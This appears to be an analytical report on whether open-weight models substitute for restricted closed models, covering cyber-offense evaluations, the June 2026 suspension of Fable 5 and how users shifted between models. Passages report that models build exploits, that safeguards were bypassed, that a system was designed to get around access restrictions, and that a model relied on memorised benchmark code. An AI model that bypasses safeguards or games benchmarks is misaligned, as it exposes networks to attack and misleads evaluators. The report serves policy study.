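Open models are cheaper for the tasks they can do. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, using the developers' advertised prices. In the first pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

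These comparisons exclude every task that the open model sometimes failed, and it may not be cheaper on those tasks. A user could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro on the network for the price of one Opus run, but that doesn't help if all 70 stall.

Prices per token can also mislead, because a cheaper model loses some of its advantage if it needs more tokens for a task. *Quantitative Analysis* found that GLM-5.2 needed far more tokens than GPT-5.5, but on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. A more capable model can also cost less because it finishes sooner. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median cost of breaking into Zero Energy was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

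Letting a cheap model work longer can make up for some of its weakness, but only while it keeps making progress. The Decoder describes a study in which Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit from two million to ten million. The length of task the model could handle, measured by how long a person would need, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

Repeating a task can help too. If Kimi K3's true chance of completing The Last Ones is one in ten, 22 runs would give it a 90% chance of at least one success. (That estimate comes from only one success in ten runs, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.) A researcher working on her own copy of a program can keep trying, so an unreliable model may be an adequate substitute for her. It may be a poor substitute for an intruder in a live network, where each failed attempt may alert somebody.

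Long tasks remain a weakness of open models. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen realistic attack scenarios with many dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical set, according to The Straits Times. Benchmark scores can also overstate the ability of a model that has seen the material before. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that when Irregular planted flaws in public code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so both kinds are likely to do worse on a company's code if it has never been public.

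Hardware is an obstacle to running an open model, but some users can rent it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips, using a compressed version that performed about as well as the developer claimed for the model. Renting doesn't help people who must keep the work on their own premises, whether to protect clients' data or to hide what they are doing.

Skill is harder to rent than computing power. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites results from CyberGym, another security benchmark, in which models produced 759 crashes that people had to sort through to confirm nine previously unknown flaws. Kumari describes a test in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with only 20 minutes of human attention. But that attention came from Anthropic's researchers, and a novice might have needed much longer or not known what to ask for.

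### Choosing what to compare the open model with

Government evaluators usually test closed models with their outer safeguards off to measure the most the models can do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. If a closed service refuses a security worker's requests, its model's high score does not help her, and an open model that is months behind may be the best one she can use. Hugging Face's staff were in this position after the break-in. AISI, CAISI and Irregular all found that the built-in safeguards of leading open models did little to prevent offensive security work. Measured lags therefore tend to understate how well open models replace closed ones for people whom the closed models' safeguards block, including some who should be blocked.

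A developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs a comparison with other open models. OpenAI made both comparisons in 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. It studied a worst case in which somebody tampers with the model to misuse it. Zhang reports one test, which covered the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were already available to download, performed comparably.

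The closed comparison suggests that gpt-oss could have replaced the closed model on this kind of question. The open comparison suggests that people could have used DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model instead, so the release of gpt-oss added little on this test. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. The best models in the study, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to separate them. The test also didn't measure what people would achieve in a laboratory, which requires trials of human uplift. The scores are too old to describe today's models, but the method is still sound. A developer that compares its release only with closed models may attribute to it risks that other open models already pose. If it compares only with open models, it may miss that each release in a series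 slightly raises the baseline for the next.

### Whether several weaker models can replace a strong one

The R Street Institute argues that restricting Mythos controlled access to one model but did not stop the capability from spreading. As evidence, it says the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running many older open models in parallel. It also says Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, matched Mythos and Fable with Fugu, a system that coordinates several models and was designed to get around access restrictions.

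The evidence for Fugu is weak. R Street relies on Sakana's own report and cites no outside test. It also doesn't say which models Fugu coordinates. If some of them are closed, Fugu shows that one closed service can replace another, and its owners could also cut off access. R Street's conclusion about open models would need support from an independent test in which Fugu, using only open models, completes tasks that Mythos can do and those models can't do separately.

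R Street has a better case with Vidoc and Aisle, but it covers only part of what Mythos can do. Aisle compared its method to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere", which describes a search for flaws. Epoch AI points out that an attacker must also build an exploit for the flaw, and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits. Kimi K3 failed to complete a single exploit on ExploitBench in July, which suggests that open models had not reproduced that advance by then, though a system that coordinated several of them might have done better. Vidoc and Aisle also searched code in which Anthropic had already reported serious flaws, so they knew there was something to find. Their results are good news for defenders, who can fix a flaw without building a complete exploit for it, but they don't show that restriction had failed to keep the more dangerous skill of building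 exploits from attackers.

### How restriction can slow the substitute

The gap between open and closed models depends partly on access to the closed ones, because a developer can distil a rival's model by training its own on the rival's answers. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that Chinese developers use distillation to close the expensive last part of the gap, and that enforcement against it would make their progress slower and costlier without ending it. The paper also credits Chinese laboratories' own research and computing power, but it does not measure how much of the progress comes from distillation.

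Individual accusations of distillation are hard to check. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven.

Restricting a closed model gives users a reason to look for an open substitute, but if distillation matters, it also leaves the developers of that substitute with fewer outputs to train on. On the day of the restriction, only demand can change, because existing open models are already trained. Any effect on later models takes months to appear. The restriction could even improve those models if new customers bring open developers more money, as R Street expects.

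The history of Mythos Preview suggests that one company's restriction doesn't slow its imitators much. Anthropic limited the model to selected partners, but about five months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it on ExploitBench. Z.ai may have learned from other companies' closed models that were available to the public, in which case a restriction by every leading developer would have had more effect. Or it may have developed the capability independently. GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2, and noze links its gains to new post-training, the later stage of training that turns a general model into a skilled assistant.

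*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method and the others then work it out and copy it, partly through distillation. Across the three eras it covers, the time open models took to catch up halved from each era to the next. Three eras allow only two comparisons, which are too few to predict the catch-up time in a fourth. The halving also happened while most leading closed models were on public sale.

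### The time defenders have to prepare

Even a restriction that delays open models by a few months can be useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during such a period. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, say comparable models have now reached malicious actors too.

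An open developer can also give defenders some warning by delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short time for any organisation that has to test an update before installing it.

Finding a flaw early helps only if the fix reaches users in time. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model identified a flaw from its fix and built an attack on it. Defenders who use their head start to find flaws may therefore expose users to attack between publishing each fix and delivering it, unless they also shorten that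 delay.

The head start also varies by ability. By June, GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's closed models on AISI's short tasks. The two Astra models' ability to break into Zero Energy is much newer, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open model with the same ability in the first half of 2027. However, AISI had warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps, and nobody can measure the lag for this ability until an open model matches it.

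## Measuring whether users switch when access is cut

People who lose access to a restricted model may wait, give up or buy something else, even when an open model can do the same work. The best chance so far to see what they do came in June 2026, when a leading closed model became unavailable within hours and a strong open one came out four days later. Several companies that handle AI traffic or payments have published figures for those weeks. The figures undercut the strongest claims about a rush to open models, but they don't show how many users of the lost model switched.

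### The order of events

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs an AI Gateway that routes requests from its customers' software to the models those customers choose. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that within four days Fable 5 was getting 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

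Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

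According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied, which removed a natural control group. If Americans had kept Fable 5, researchers could have compared them with foreign users over the same weeks, and anything that affected both groups equally would have cancelled out.

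Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Most of the published figures are totals for each company, so they don't show switches between Anthropic's models. If a customer went back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, her tokens still count as Anthropic's.

Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available through its API on 16 June and published the weights the next day. *Quantitative Analysis*, the yage.ai study of OpenRouter's data, dates the release to one day after the ban in its text but four days after in its daily table. GLM-5.2 ranked second to Opus 4.8 on three long coding benchmarks, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. A programmer who wanted the best remaining model for that kind of work could therefore still buy Opus 4.8 from Anthropic.

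Shortly after the order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, Dawn reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly objected to the government "picking winners and losers". This restriction is harder to study than the withdrawal of Fable 5 because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale and had no users to lose. The diversion ratio divides by lost use, which is hypothetical here. The approvals can't have kept many businesses out for long, because by July GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens that firms bought from OpenAI in a sample described in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

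The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Vercel dates the model's return to 1 July and *Quantitative Analysis* to 3 July. It returned with the usage cap and new billing, and *Quantitative Analysis* reports that coding and debugging tasks also began falling back automatically to Opus 4.8. Because of these changes, the return is not a clean test of whether users come back when access is restored.

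### How much of GLM's gain the suspension could explain

The OpenRouter data in *Quantitative Analysis* count only prompt tokens, the text that users send to models. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, to 5.63 trillion, between the weeks starting 9 June and 23 June. GLM's daily traffic rose from about 63 billion tokens to about 330 billion, a gain of roughly 1.87 trillion a week.

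The largest share of GLM's gain that could have come from Anthropic's lost traffic is:

$$\frac{A^{*} - A}{\Delta G}$$

Here A is Anthropic's actual traffic in the later week, ΔG is GLM's gain, and A* is the traffic Anthropic would have had without the suspension. The answer depends heavily on the assumed value of A*, which nobody observed.

| Anthropic's traffic without the suspension | A* (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's loss | Largest share of GLM's gain |
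|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the week of 2 June | 4.6 | None | 0% |
| Same as in the week of 9 June | 5.95 | 0.32 | 17% |
| Same market share as in the week of 2 June | 6.1 | 0.48 | 26% |
| Growth in line with the market from the week of 9 June | 6.6 | 0.94 | 50% |

The week of 9 June is an awkward baseline because it begins with the launch of Fable 5, a much-discussed model, and ends with three full days when nobody could use it. The week before has neither problem, but using it assumes that Fable 5 would have brought Anthropic no lasting traffic.

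A* could also be higher than any figure in the table. For Anthropic's loss to explain all of GLM's gain, Anthropic's traffic would have had to reach 7.5 trillion tokens, 26% more than in the week of 9 June. That seems like a lot for two weeks in which the market grew by about 10%, but the figures alone can't rule it out, because Anthropic's traffic had grown by roughly 30% from the week of 2 June to the week of 9 June. Fradkin found that new models on OpenRouter gain users quickly and then level off within weeks, which makes another jump of that size less likely.

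Each percentage in the table is an upper bound on the diversion ratio, because it assumes that all the lost tokens went to GLM. The actual ratio can't be calculated from vendor totals, which don't show how many tokens moved between any two companies. The totals would be the same if all 0.32 trillion lost tokens had gone to OpenAI and GLM's customers had come from elsewhere.

The inference is weak, as the changes at other companies show. The approximate figures below, in trillions of tokens a week, are each vendor's share multiplied by OpenRouter's total, except GLM's, which come from the daily counts.

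| Vendor | Week of 9 June | Week of 23 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 4.5 | 3.6 | −0.9 |
| Tencent | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| Anthropic | 5.95 | 5.63 | −0.3 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| Xiaomi | 4.1 | 4.8 | +0.7 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0.4 | 2.3 | +1.9 |

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, lost almost three times as many tokens as Anthropic, although nobody had restricted its models. OpenAI gained nearly twice what Anthropic lost. Anthropic's loss and GLM's gain therefore don't show that customers moved from one to the other, since Anthropic's customers could equally have gone to OpenAI and GLM's could have come from MiniMax. The combined share of the five Chinese vendors fell from 67.6% to 65.8%, so there was no general move towards Chinese models on OpenRouter in those two weeks.

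The weekly table also wrongly gives GLM 0% of traffic before the release of GLM-5.2, when its 63 billion tokens a day were about 1.5% of the total. The eight vendors' shares add up to 99.9% in the week of 9 June but only 95.2% in the week of 23 June, possibly because the earlier totals leave out small vendors. If so, Anthropic's share in the earlier week was lower than 20.7%, and the market grew more slowly than it appears to have. Both corrections would reduce the 50% ceiling.

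Other counts of OpenRouter's traffic differ from those in *Quantitative Analysis*. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), an investor research note updated in June, puts DeepSeek's traffic at 3 trillion tokens a day, while the shares in *Quantitative Analysis* imply about 1 trillion. Sacra's figure for the whole platform, about 250 trillion tokens a month, is also roughly double the total in *Quantitative Analysis*. Counting answers as well as prompts would close some of the gap, but it would close all of it only if answers were about as long as prompts. A researcher would need OpenRouter's complete records for the period before relying on small changes in share.

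### What would have happened anyway

The surge in GLM's traffic looks like what happens after most strong open releases. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Use of open models jumped when developers released major models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. No comparable withdrawal of a closed model preceded those releases, so GLM-5.2's traffic might well have surged without one.

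*Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct loss from Fable 5's withdrawal to be limited, because the model had been available for only 72 hours and companies had not yet built much around it. This would make the June episode a poor guide to what happens when a government withdraws a model that firms have used for a year. Those firms would have more work to move, but moving it would be harder because their prompts, tests and staff habits would be fitted to the old model.

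Open models had been gaining for months by then. They reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium. But in a post dated 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive, the investor Tunguz (2026) put open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models. The two sources may define the share differently, though that is unlikely to explain a doubling.

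The shift to open-weight models sped up after Fable 5 came back, which suggests that the suspension did not cause much of it. Open-weight models handled 28.4% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway on 24 June, in the middle of the suspension, and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Some of those customers may have lost confidence in American models in June and taken two months to act, but the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July and the much lower price of open models are simpler explanations for the summer's growth.

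### Vercel's figures for the same weeks

Anthropic's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 26% to 32% in May and was still 32% in June, even though Fable 5 was unavailable for most of June (Vercel, 2026). The gateway's total volume grew by 29% in June, so Anthropic's traffic there must have grown by about as much. A monthly average could hide a rise before 12 June and a fall after it, but Vercel's data don't show the loss that OpenRouter's do.

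GLM-5.2 spread quickly among Vercel's customers, though many of them may only have been trying it. Quartz reported that a Vercel executive told CNBC that daily tokens grew about 27-fold in the model's first full week, and the number of customers about 80-fold. That means average use per customer fell by about two-thirds. The growth is also measured from launch day, when there was almost no traffic, and the figures don't show what the customers used before.

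Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5's daily volume in July returned almost exactly to its level before the ban, but that nine in ten of the teams using it that month had not used it before. One could infer that nearly all the original users had left for good.

The figure doesn't establish that, because Vercel doesn't give the number of teams. If 100 teams used Fable 5 in June and 1,000 used it in July, a 10% share of old users would mean that all 100 had come back. If only 100 teams used it in July, the same share would mean that 10 had come back and 90 had gone. Teams also had a full month to try the model in July, compared with four days in June, so many July users would have been new even if nobody had left.

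Spending on the gateway gives a better clue to what people use instead of Fable 5. After Fable 5 returned, it quickly grew to 13.2% of all spending, but Anthropic's total share rose only from 61% in June to 65.1% in July. If Fable 5's share for all of July was close to 13.2%, the share of Anthropic's other models fell by about 9 percentage points. Much of Fable 5's revenue therefore seems to have come from customers who would otherwise have paid for Opus or another Anthropic model. They would probably have gone back to those models when Fable 5 disappeared, but we can't trace the money exactly because Google's share also fell in July and open models grew.

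Vercel's figures also show that users often switch models when access is not restricted. Google's share of tokens fell from 24.0% in June to 10.7% in July, a loss more than four times the size of Anthropic's on OpenRouter. Most of the share Google lost went to DeepSeek. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both months, three in five changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Finding that many Fable 5 users changed models in June would therefore be weak evidence that the restriction caused the change, unless those users were compared with teams that had never used Fable 5.

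The same report says that demand for Kimi K3 was "new rather than diverted", because its traffic grew quickly while that of older Kimi models fell only slightly. This comparison shows that K3 took little traffic from Moonshot's earlier models, but a study of restriction would need to know whether K3 replaced use of Anthropic's or Google's models, which the comparison can't show.

### What businesses pay for

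Payment records measure customers rather than tokens, so a few very heavy users can't dominate them. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (Ramp, 2026) uses spending by American businesses on Ramp's platform. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% during the month of the suspension, and then to 43.5% in July.

Ramp counts a business as a possible user of open models if it pays for a platform that serves many models. In June, 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI paid for such a platform, and 93.2% of that group also paid Anthropic. The median business in the group spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the median business that paid for AI. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that open and Chinese models don't appear to be replacing the big American AI companies and may instead let these businesses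 do more.

However, the payment figures count customers, so they don't show how much work a firm moved between models. A firm that moved 80% of its work from Claude to GLM but kept one Claude subscription would still count as a customer of both. The figures do suggest that few American businesses left Anthropic altogether in response to the suspension.

In the first month after access was restored, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company. Ramp attributes this to the price, about twice that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As a rough check on the earlier arithmetic, 6% of Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic in the week of 9 June is about 0.36 trillion tokens, close to Anthropic's measured loss of 0.32 trillion but only about a fifth of GLM's gain. The two samples differ, and July's users had to accept the new terms,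 so the match may be a coincidence. But if Fable 5's share would have settled near 6% in June, its withdrawal could not account for most of GLM's new traffic unless customers also left Anthropic's other models.

Businesses that cut back on expensive models later in the year appear to have usually replaced them with cheaper closed models, often from the same company. Kharazian reports in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell to 45% from a peak of 53% in August, as some companies made standard models the default for their staff. He says open models don't seem to be driving this drop. Only 6.4% of AI-spending businesses used the platforms that offer them.

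### Companies' own reasons

Companies that explain why they switched mostly cite cost. Lindy's chief executive said the company's switch from Claude to DeepSeek saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. A researcher who saw such a switch only in June's traffic data could easily attribute it to the suspension.

The developer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quotes, gives a similar account of his own team. He called Fable 5 "incredible", but it cost so much that the team began to sort its work by how good a model each part needed. Opus, GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and even GLM were good enough for most of the team's code. Such a team may use an open model more often after a restriction because it already knows which jobs can move. But it may also have moved those jobs beforehand, in which case the restriction would divert less work.

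Accounts like these are the only evidence that includes users' motives, but reporters look for people with a story to tell. They are unlikely to contact a firm that spent 18 days on Opus 4.8 without noticing much difference, and someone who moved to an open model to avoid being watched is unlikely to talk to them.

### Whom the samples leave out

| Source | Whom it covers | Who or what is missing |
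|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers and users who choose among hundreds of models through one service | Subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT, and firms that buy directly from a developer |
| Vercel | Companies and developers whose applications use its gateway | The same groups, and from its open-weight shares, models served by outside hosts |
| Ramp | American businesses that pay through its platform | Individuals, foreign firms and anyone using free services |
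| Companies' own accounts | Firms willing to explain their choice in public | Firms that stayed put, and people with something to hide |

OpenRouter's customers probably switch more readily than most, and many don't need the best model. Tunguz estimates that 84% of the platform's tokens go to models below the state of the art. Customers who don't need the best model would have had little reason to buy Fable 5 at its price, so we can learn little from them about the users who depended on it.

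The government was targeting foreign users, but the figures barely distinguish them from other users. More than half of OpenRouter's use in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, who located users by billing address. A breakdown of the June traffic by country would help, although a foreigner working in California would still be counted as American. Ramp's sample contains only American businesses, which lost Fable 5 as a side effect.

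Vercel's figures count open-weight models only when one of four Chinese developers serves its own model on the gateway. If a bank used GLM-5.2 through an American host to keep its data in the United States, those tokens would not count towards the open-weight share. Ramp's measure can overcount open-weight use, because the platforms it counts also sell access to closed models.

All three data sets omit people who download a model and run it on hardware they already own. These users send no requests through a gateway and may not pay anyone for the model. Their work would also be the hardest to monitor. The published figures could therefore overstate how much ordinary work moved because of the suspension and still miss most of the switching that would worry a regulator. The economists' studies of OpenRouter don't fill this gap because they examine releases and prices, and a customer who tries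 something new may behave quite differently from one who has just lost a tool.

### Other losses of access

A ban in a single country provides a control group, which the June suspension lacked. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data-protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. People elsewhere in Europe kept their access, so researchers could separate the effect of the ban from other changes by comparing Italian users with French or German ones over those weeks. They could learn little about open-weight models this way, because few of them could do ChatGPT's work at the time. Italians could also keep using ChatGPT by disguising their location, an option Fable 5's users didn't have because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere.

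Another case arose from a commercial dispute in 2026. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying its models to the tool. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day and said it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms of service.

Fable 5's users had no time to prepare, so any sudden change on 13 June would have been easy to date. Cursor's users had eleven weeks' notice and could start moving in September. Comparing the weeks just before and just after the cut-off would miss everyone who had already left, and might understate the effect. The weeks before 28 August would be a better baseline, although SpaceX had announced the purchase in June and some users may have expected trouble from then on.

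The possible shift is also small. *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell as saying that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic. Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, but if he is right, at most about 5% of Cursor's traffic could move to open models as a direct result, and changes of that size happen in an ordinary month.

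Users who want to keep using a leading closed model can easily switch to Claude, which Cursor also offers. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that a programmer can also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor, either by connecting her own OpenAI account, which works for chat and agent tasks but not for features such as autocomplete, or by installing OpenAI's coding extension in the editor. If she does either, the traffic under Cursor's contract falls and OpenAI's direct traffic rises. A study based only on Cursor's records could then count her as having left OpenAI when she had only changed which company billed her.

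## Tracing where the computing moves

A programmer who connects her own OpenAI account to Cursor doesn't move her computing, because OpenAI still provides it. Switching to an open model can barely move the work, or it can move it to another continent or to a laptop at home. Token counts alone can't distinguish these cases, because they record which model did the work but not which machine ran it.

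### Four meanings of "where"

The location of AI use can mean the building that holds the chips, the country whose law applies, the company that runs the service, or whoever can see the use and stop it. Suppose a firm in Berlin uses a closed model that an American company runs on chips in Dublin. German, Irish and American authorities may all have some claim over the firm's data, the American authorities because the United States, like China, can compel its companies to hand over data they store abroad. The American company can also close the firm's account at any time.

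*Beyond Training* (2026), which classifies ways of governing AI models while they are in use, cites a scheme with three levels of control over computing: the territory where the chips are, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip's maker. The scheme has no separate level for who can see and stop the use, which may be the only thing that changes when a customer switches to open weights. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to both Claude and open-weight models. A customer who moves from Claude to an open-weight model there may keep the same building, law and operator, but Anthropic can no longer withdraw the model the customer depends on.

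Closed models don't have a fixed location either. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic lets customers choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere in its global network. Customers on the global setting may already have had requests processed in several countries before the restriction. A study that assumes all Claude use started in the United States could therefore count processing that was already abroad as having moved there after the restriction.

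### Five places an open model can run

| Where the model runs | Building | Whose law applies, besides the user's | Who runs it | Who can see and stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The open developer's own service | The developer's choice | The developer's country and the building's | The developer | The developer |
| A third-party host | The host's choice, or a region the customer picks | The host's country and the building's | The host | The host |
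| Rented cloud machines | A region the customer picks | The cloud company's country and the building's | The customer | The customer, though the cloud company can shut the machines down |
| A company's own servers | The company's premises | The building's country | The company | The company |
| A personal machine | A home or office | The building's country | The owner | The owner |

The developer's own service doesn't depend on open weights. Z.ai sold GLM-5.2 through its API a day before it published the weights, and a user who left Fable 5 for that API could have done so even if Z.ai had never published them. The release of the weights therefore didn't move that user's work, though the restriction may have. Similarly, Vercel's open-weight figures count only models that Chinese developers served themselves, so they are evidence of work moving to Chinese companies but very weak evidence about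 downloads.

A third-party host can be in the user's own country, so switching to a Chinese model may change the operator without sending any data to China.

A customer who installs the weights on rented cloud machines takes over running the model. The cloud company knows how many chips she rents and for how long, but it doesn't normally read her prompts. Governments that want computing under national control often buy a version of this arrangement. Stanford HAI surveyed "sovereign" AI products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control over computing and data but often rearrange a country's dependencies. For instance, a ministry could move its computing to a data center in its own country and still rely on an American company to maintain the systems inside it.

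Only the last two routes take the work out of the reach of every AI or cloud company. Hugging Face chose one of them when it used its own servers to investigate the break-in it had suffered. That changed which building the work ran in, who operated the servers and who could see the work, though American law probably still applied.

### How the same weights become different services

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how much third-party hosts differ. It uses data from the last quarter of 2025 collected by AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests to them. The data include price lists, continuous speed measurements, tests of the hosts' software interfaces and a sample of request logs. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models.

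Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models. Speed, reliability and maximum document length varied much more. Less than 0.3% of responses were slow at some hosts, compared with almost 5% at others. Some hosts returned an empty reply marked as a success, so the customer's software couldn't detect that the request had failed. A host can also compress the model, fine-tune it or add a safety filter, and still sell it under the original name. The researchers didn't establish whether the hosts were running the exact weights that the developers had published.

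These differences limit which hosts a user can switch to. A lawyer with a 300-page contract can't use a host that accepts only short documents, however cheap it is. Software interfaces narrow the choice further. Of the 18 hosts in the compatibility tests, an average of 12.2 offered each model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 offered it through one compatible with Anthropic's. If this was still true in June 2026, a firm that had written its software for Claude would have found few hosts it could switch to without changing its code.

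The destination can also vary by request, because routing software chooses a host for each one. Li and colleagues estimate that this software cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests to one Qwen model by 37.8%, compared with the official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routed requests ran about 90% faster on average than requests sent directly to the developer. Speed or another performance measure determined the host in 77.1% of the default routing settings. A customer who uses such software may not know which company handled her request or in which country.

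The study provides less evidence about location. It defines a hosted service by eight properties, including the host, the price and the time of measurement, but not the building or what the host logs. About 89% of the requests appeared to come from inside China, although the researchers warn that this may reflect where accounts or network connections were. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing is worthwhile.

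### Turning tokens into computing

Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token:

$$C \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times T$$

Here C is the number of operations, N_active is the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and T is the number of tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so Li and colleagues recommend estimating the computing per token from the active parameters rather than the total. For Meta's Muse Spark Open, an estimate based on the total would be about 19 times too high.

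By this formula, a trillion tokens take about 4 × 10²² operations on a model with 20 billion active parameters and 2 × 10²³ on one with 100 billion. The table shows a hypothetical case in which users move from a closed model of the larger size to an open model of the smaller size. Its figures are illustrative except for the ratio of 2.6, which is based on yage.ai's measurement of the tokens that GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 needed for the same task.

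| | Tokens (trillion) | Operations | Change in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model before the switch | 1.0 | 2.0 × 10²³ | |
| Open model, same number of tokens | 1.0 | 4.0 × 10²² | 80% less |
| Open model, 2.6 times as many tokens per task | 2.6 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 48% less |
| The same, with users doing twice as many tasks | 5.2 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 4% more |

In the third row, users do the same tasks as before the switch, but the number of tokens more than doubles while the computing falls by about half. Somebody who looked only at tokens would wrongly conclude that the switch had greatly increased AI use. In the last row, total computing is almost back to its original level, but half of it is for new tasks.

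It isn't clear how much extra use low prices bring. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower got only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that relation held across much larger price gaps, a model at a fifth of the price would get roughly a tenth more use, far short of the doubling in the table. But cheap and expensive models also differ in quality, so the comparison doesn't show how a customer responds to a price cut. The researchers also saw signs of the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it becomes cheaper to use. Developers built some very cheap, fast models into many more products, although the study didn't test whether price was the cause.

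The formula leaves out several things that affect the result:

- Relating each token to all the earlier ones takes extra computing, which grows with the length of the text.
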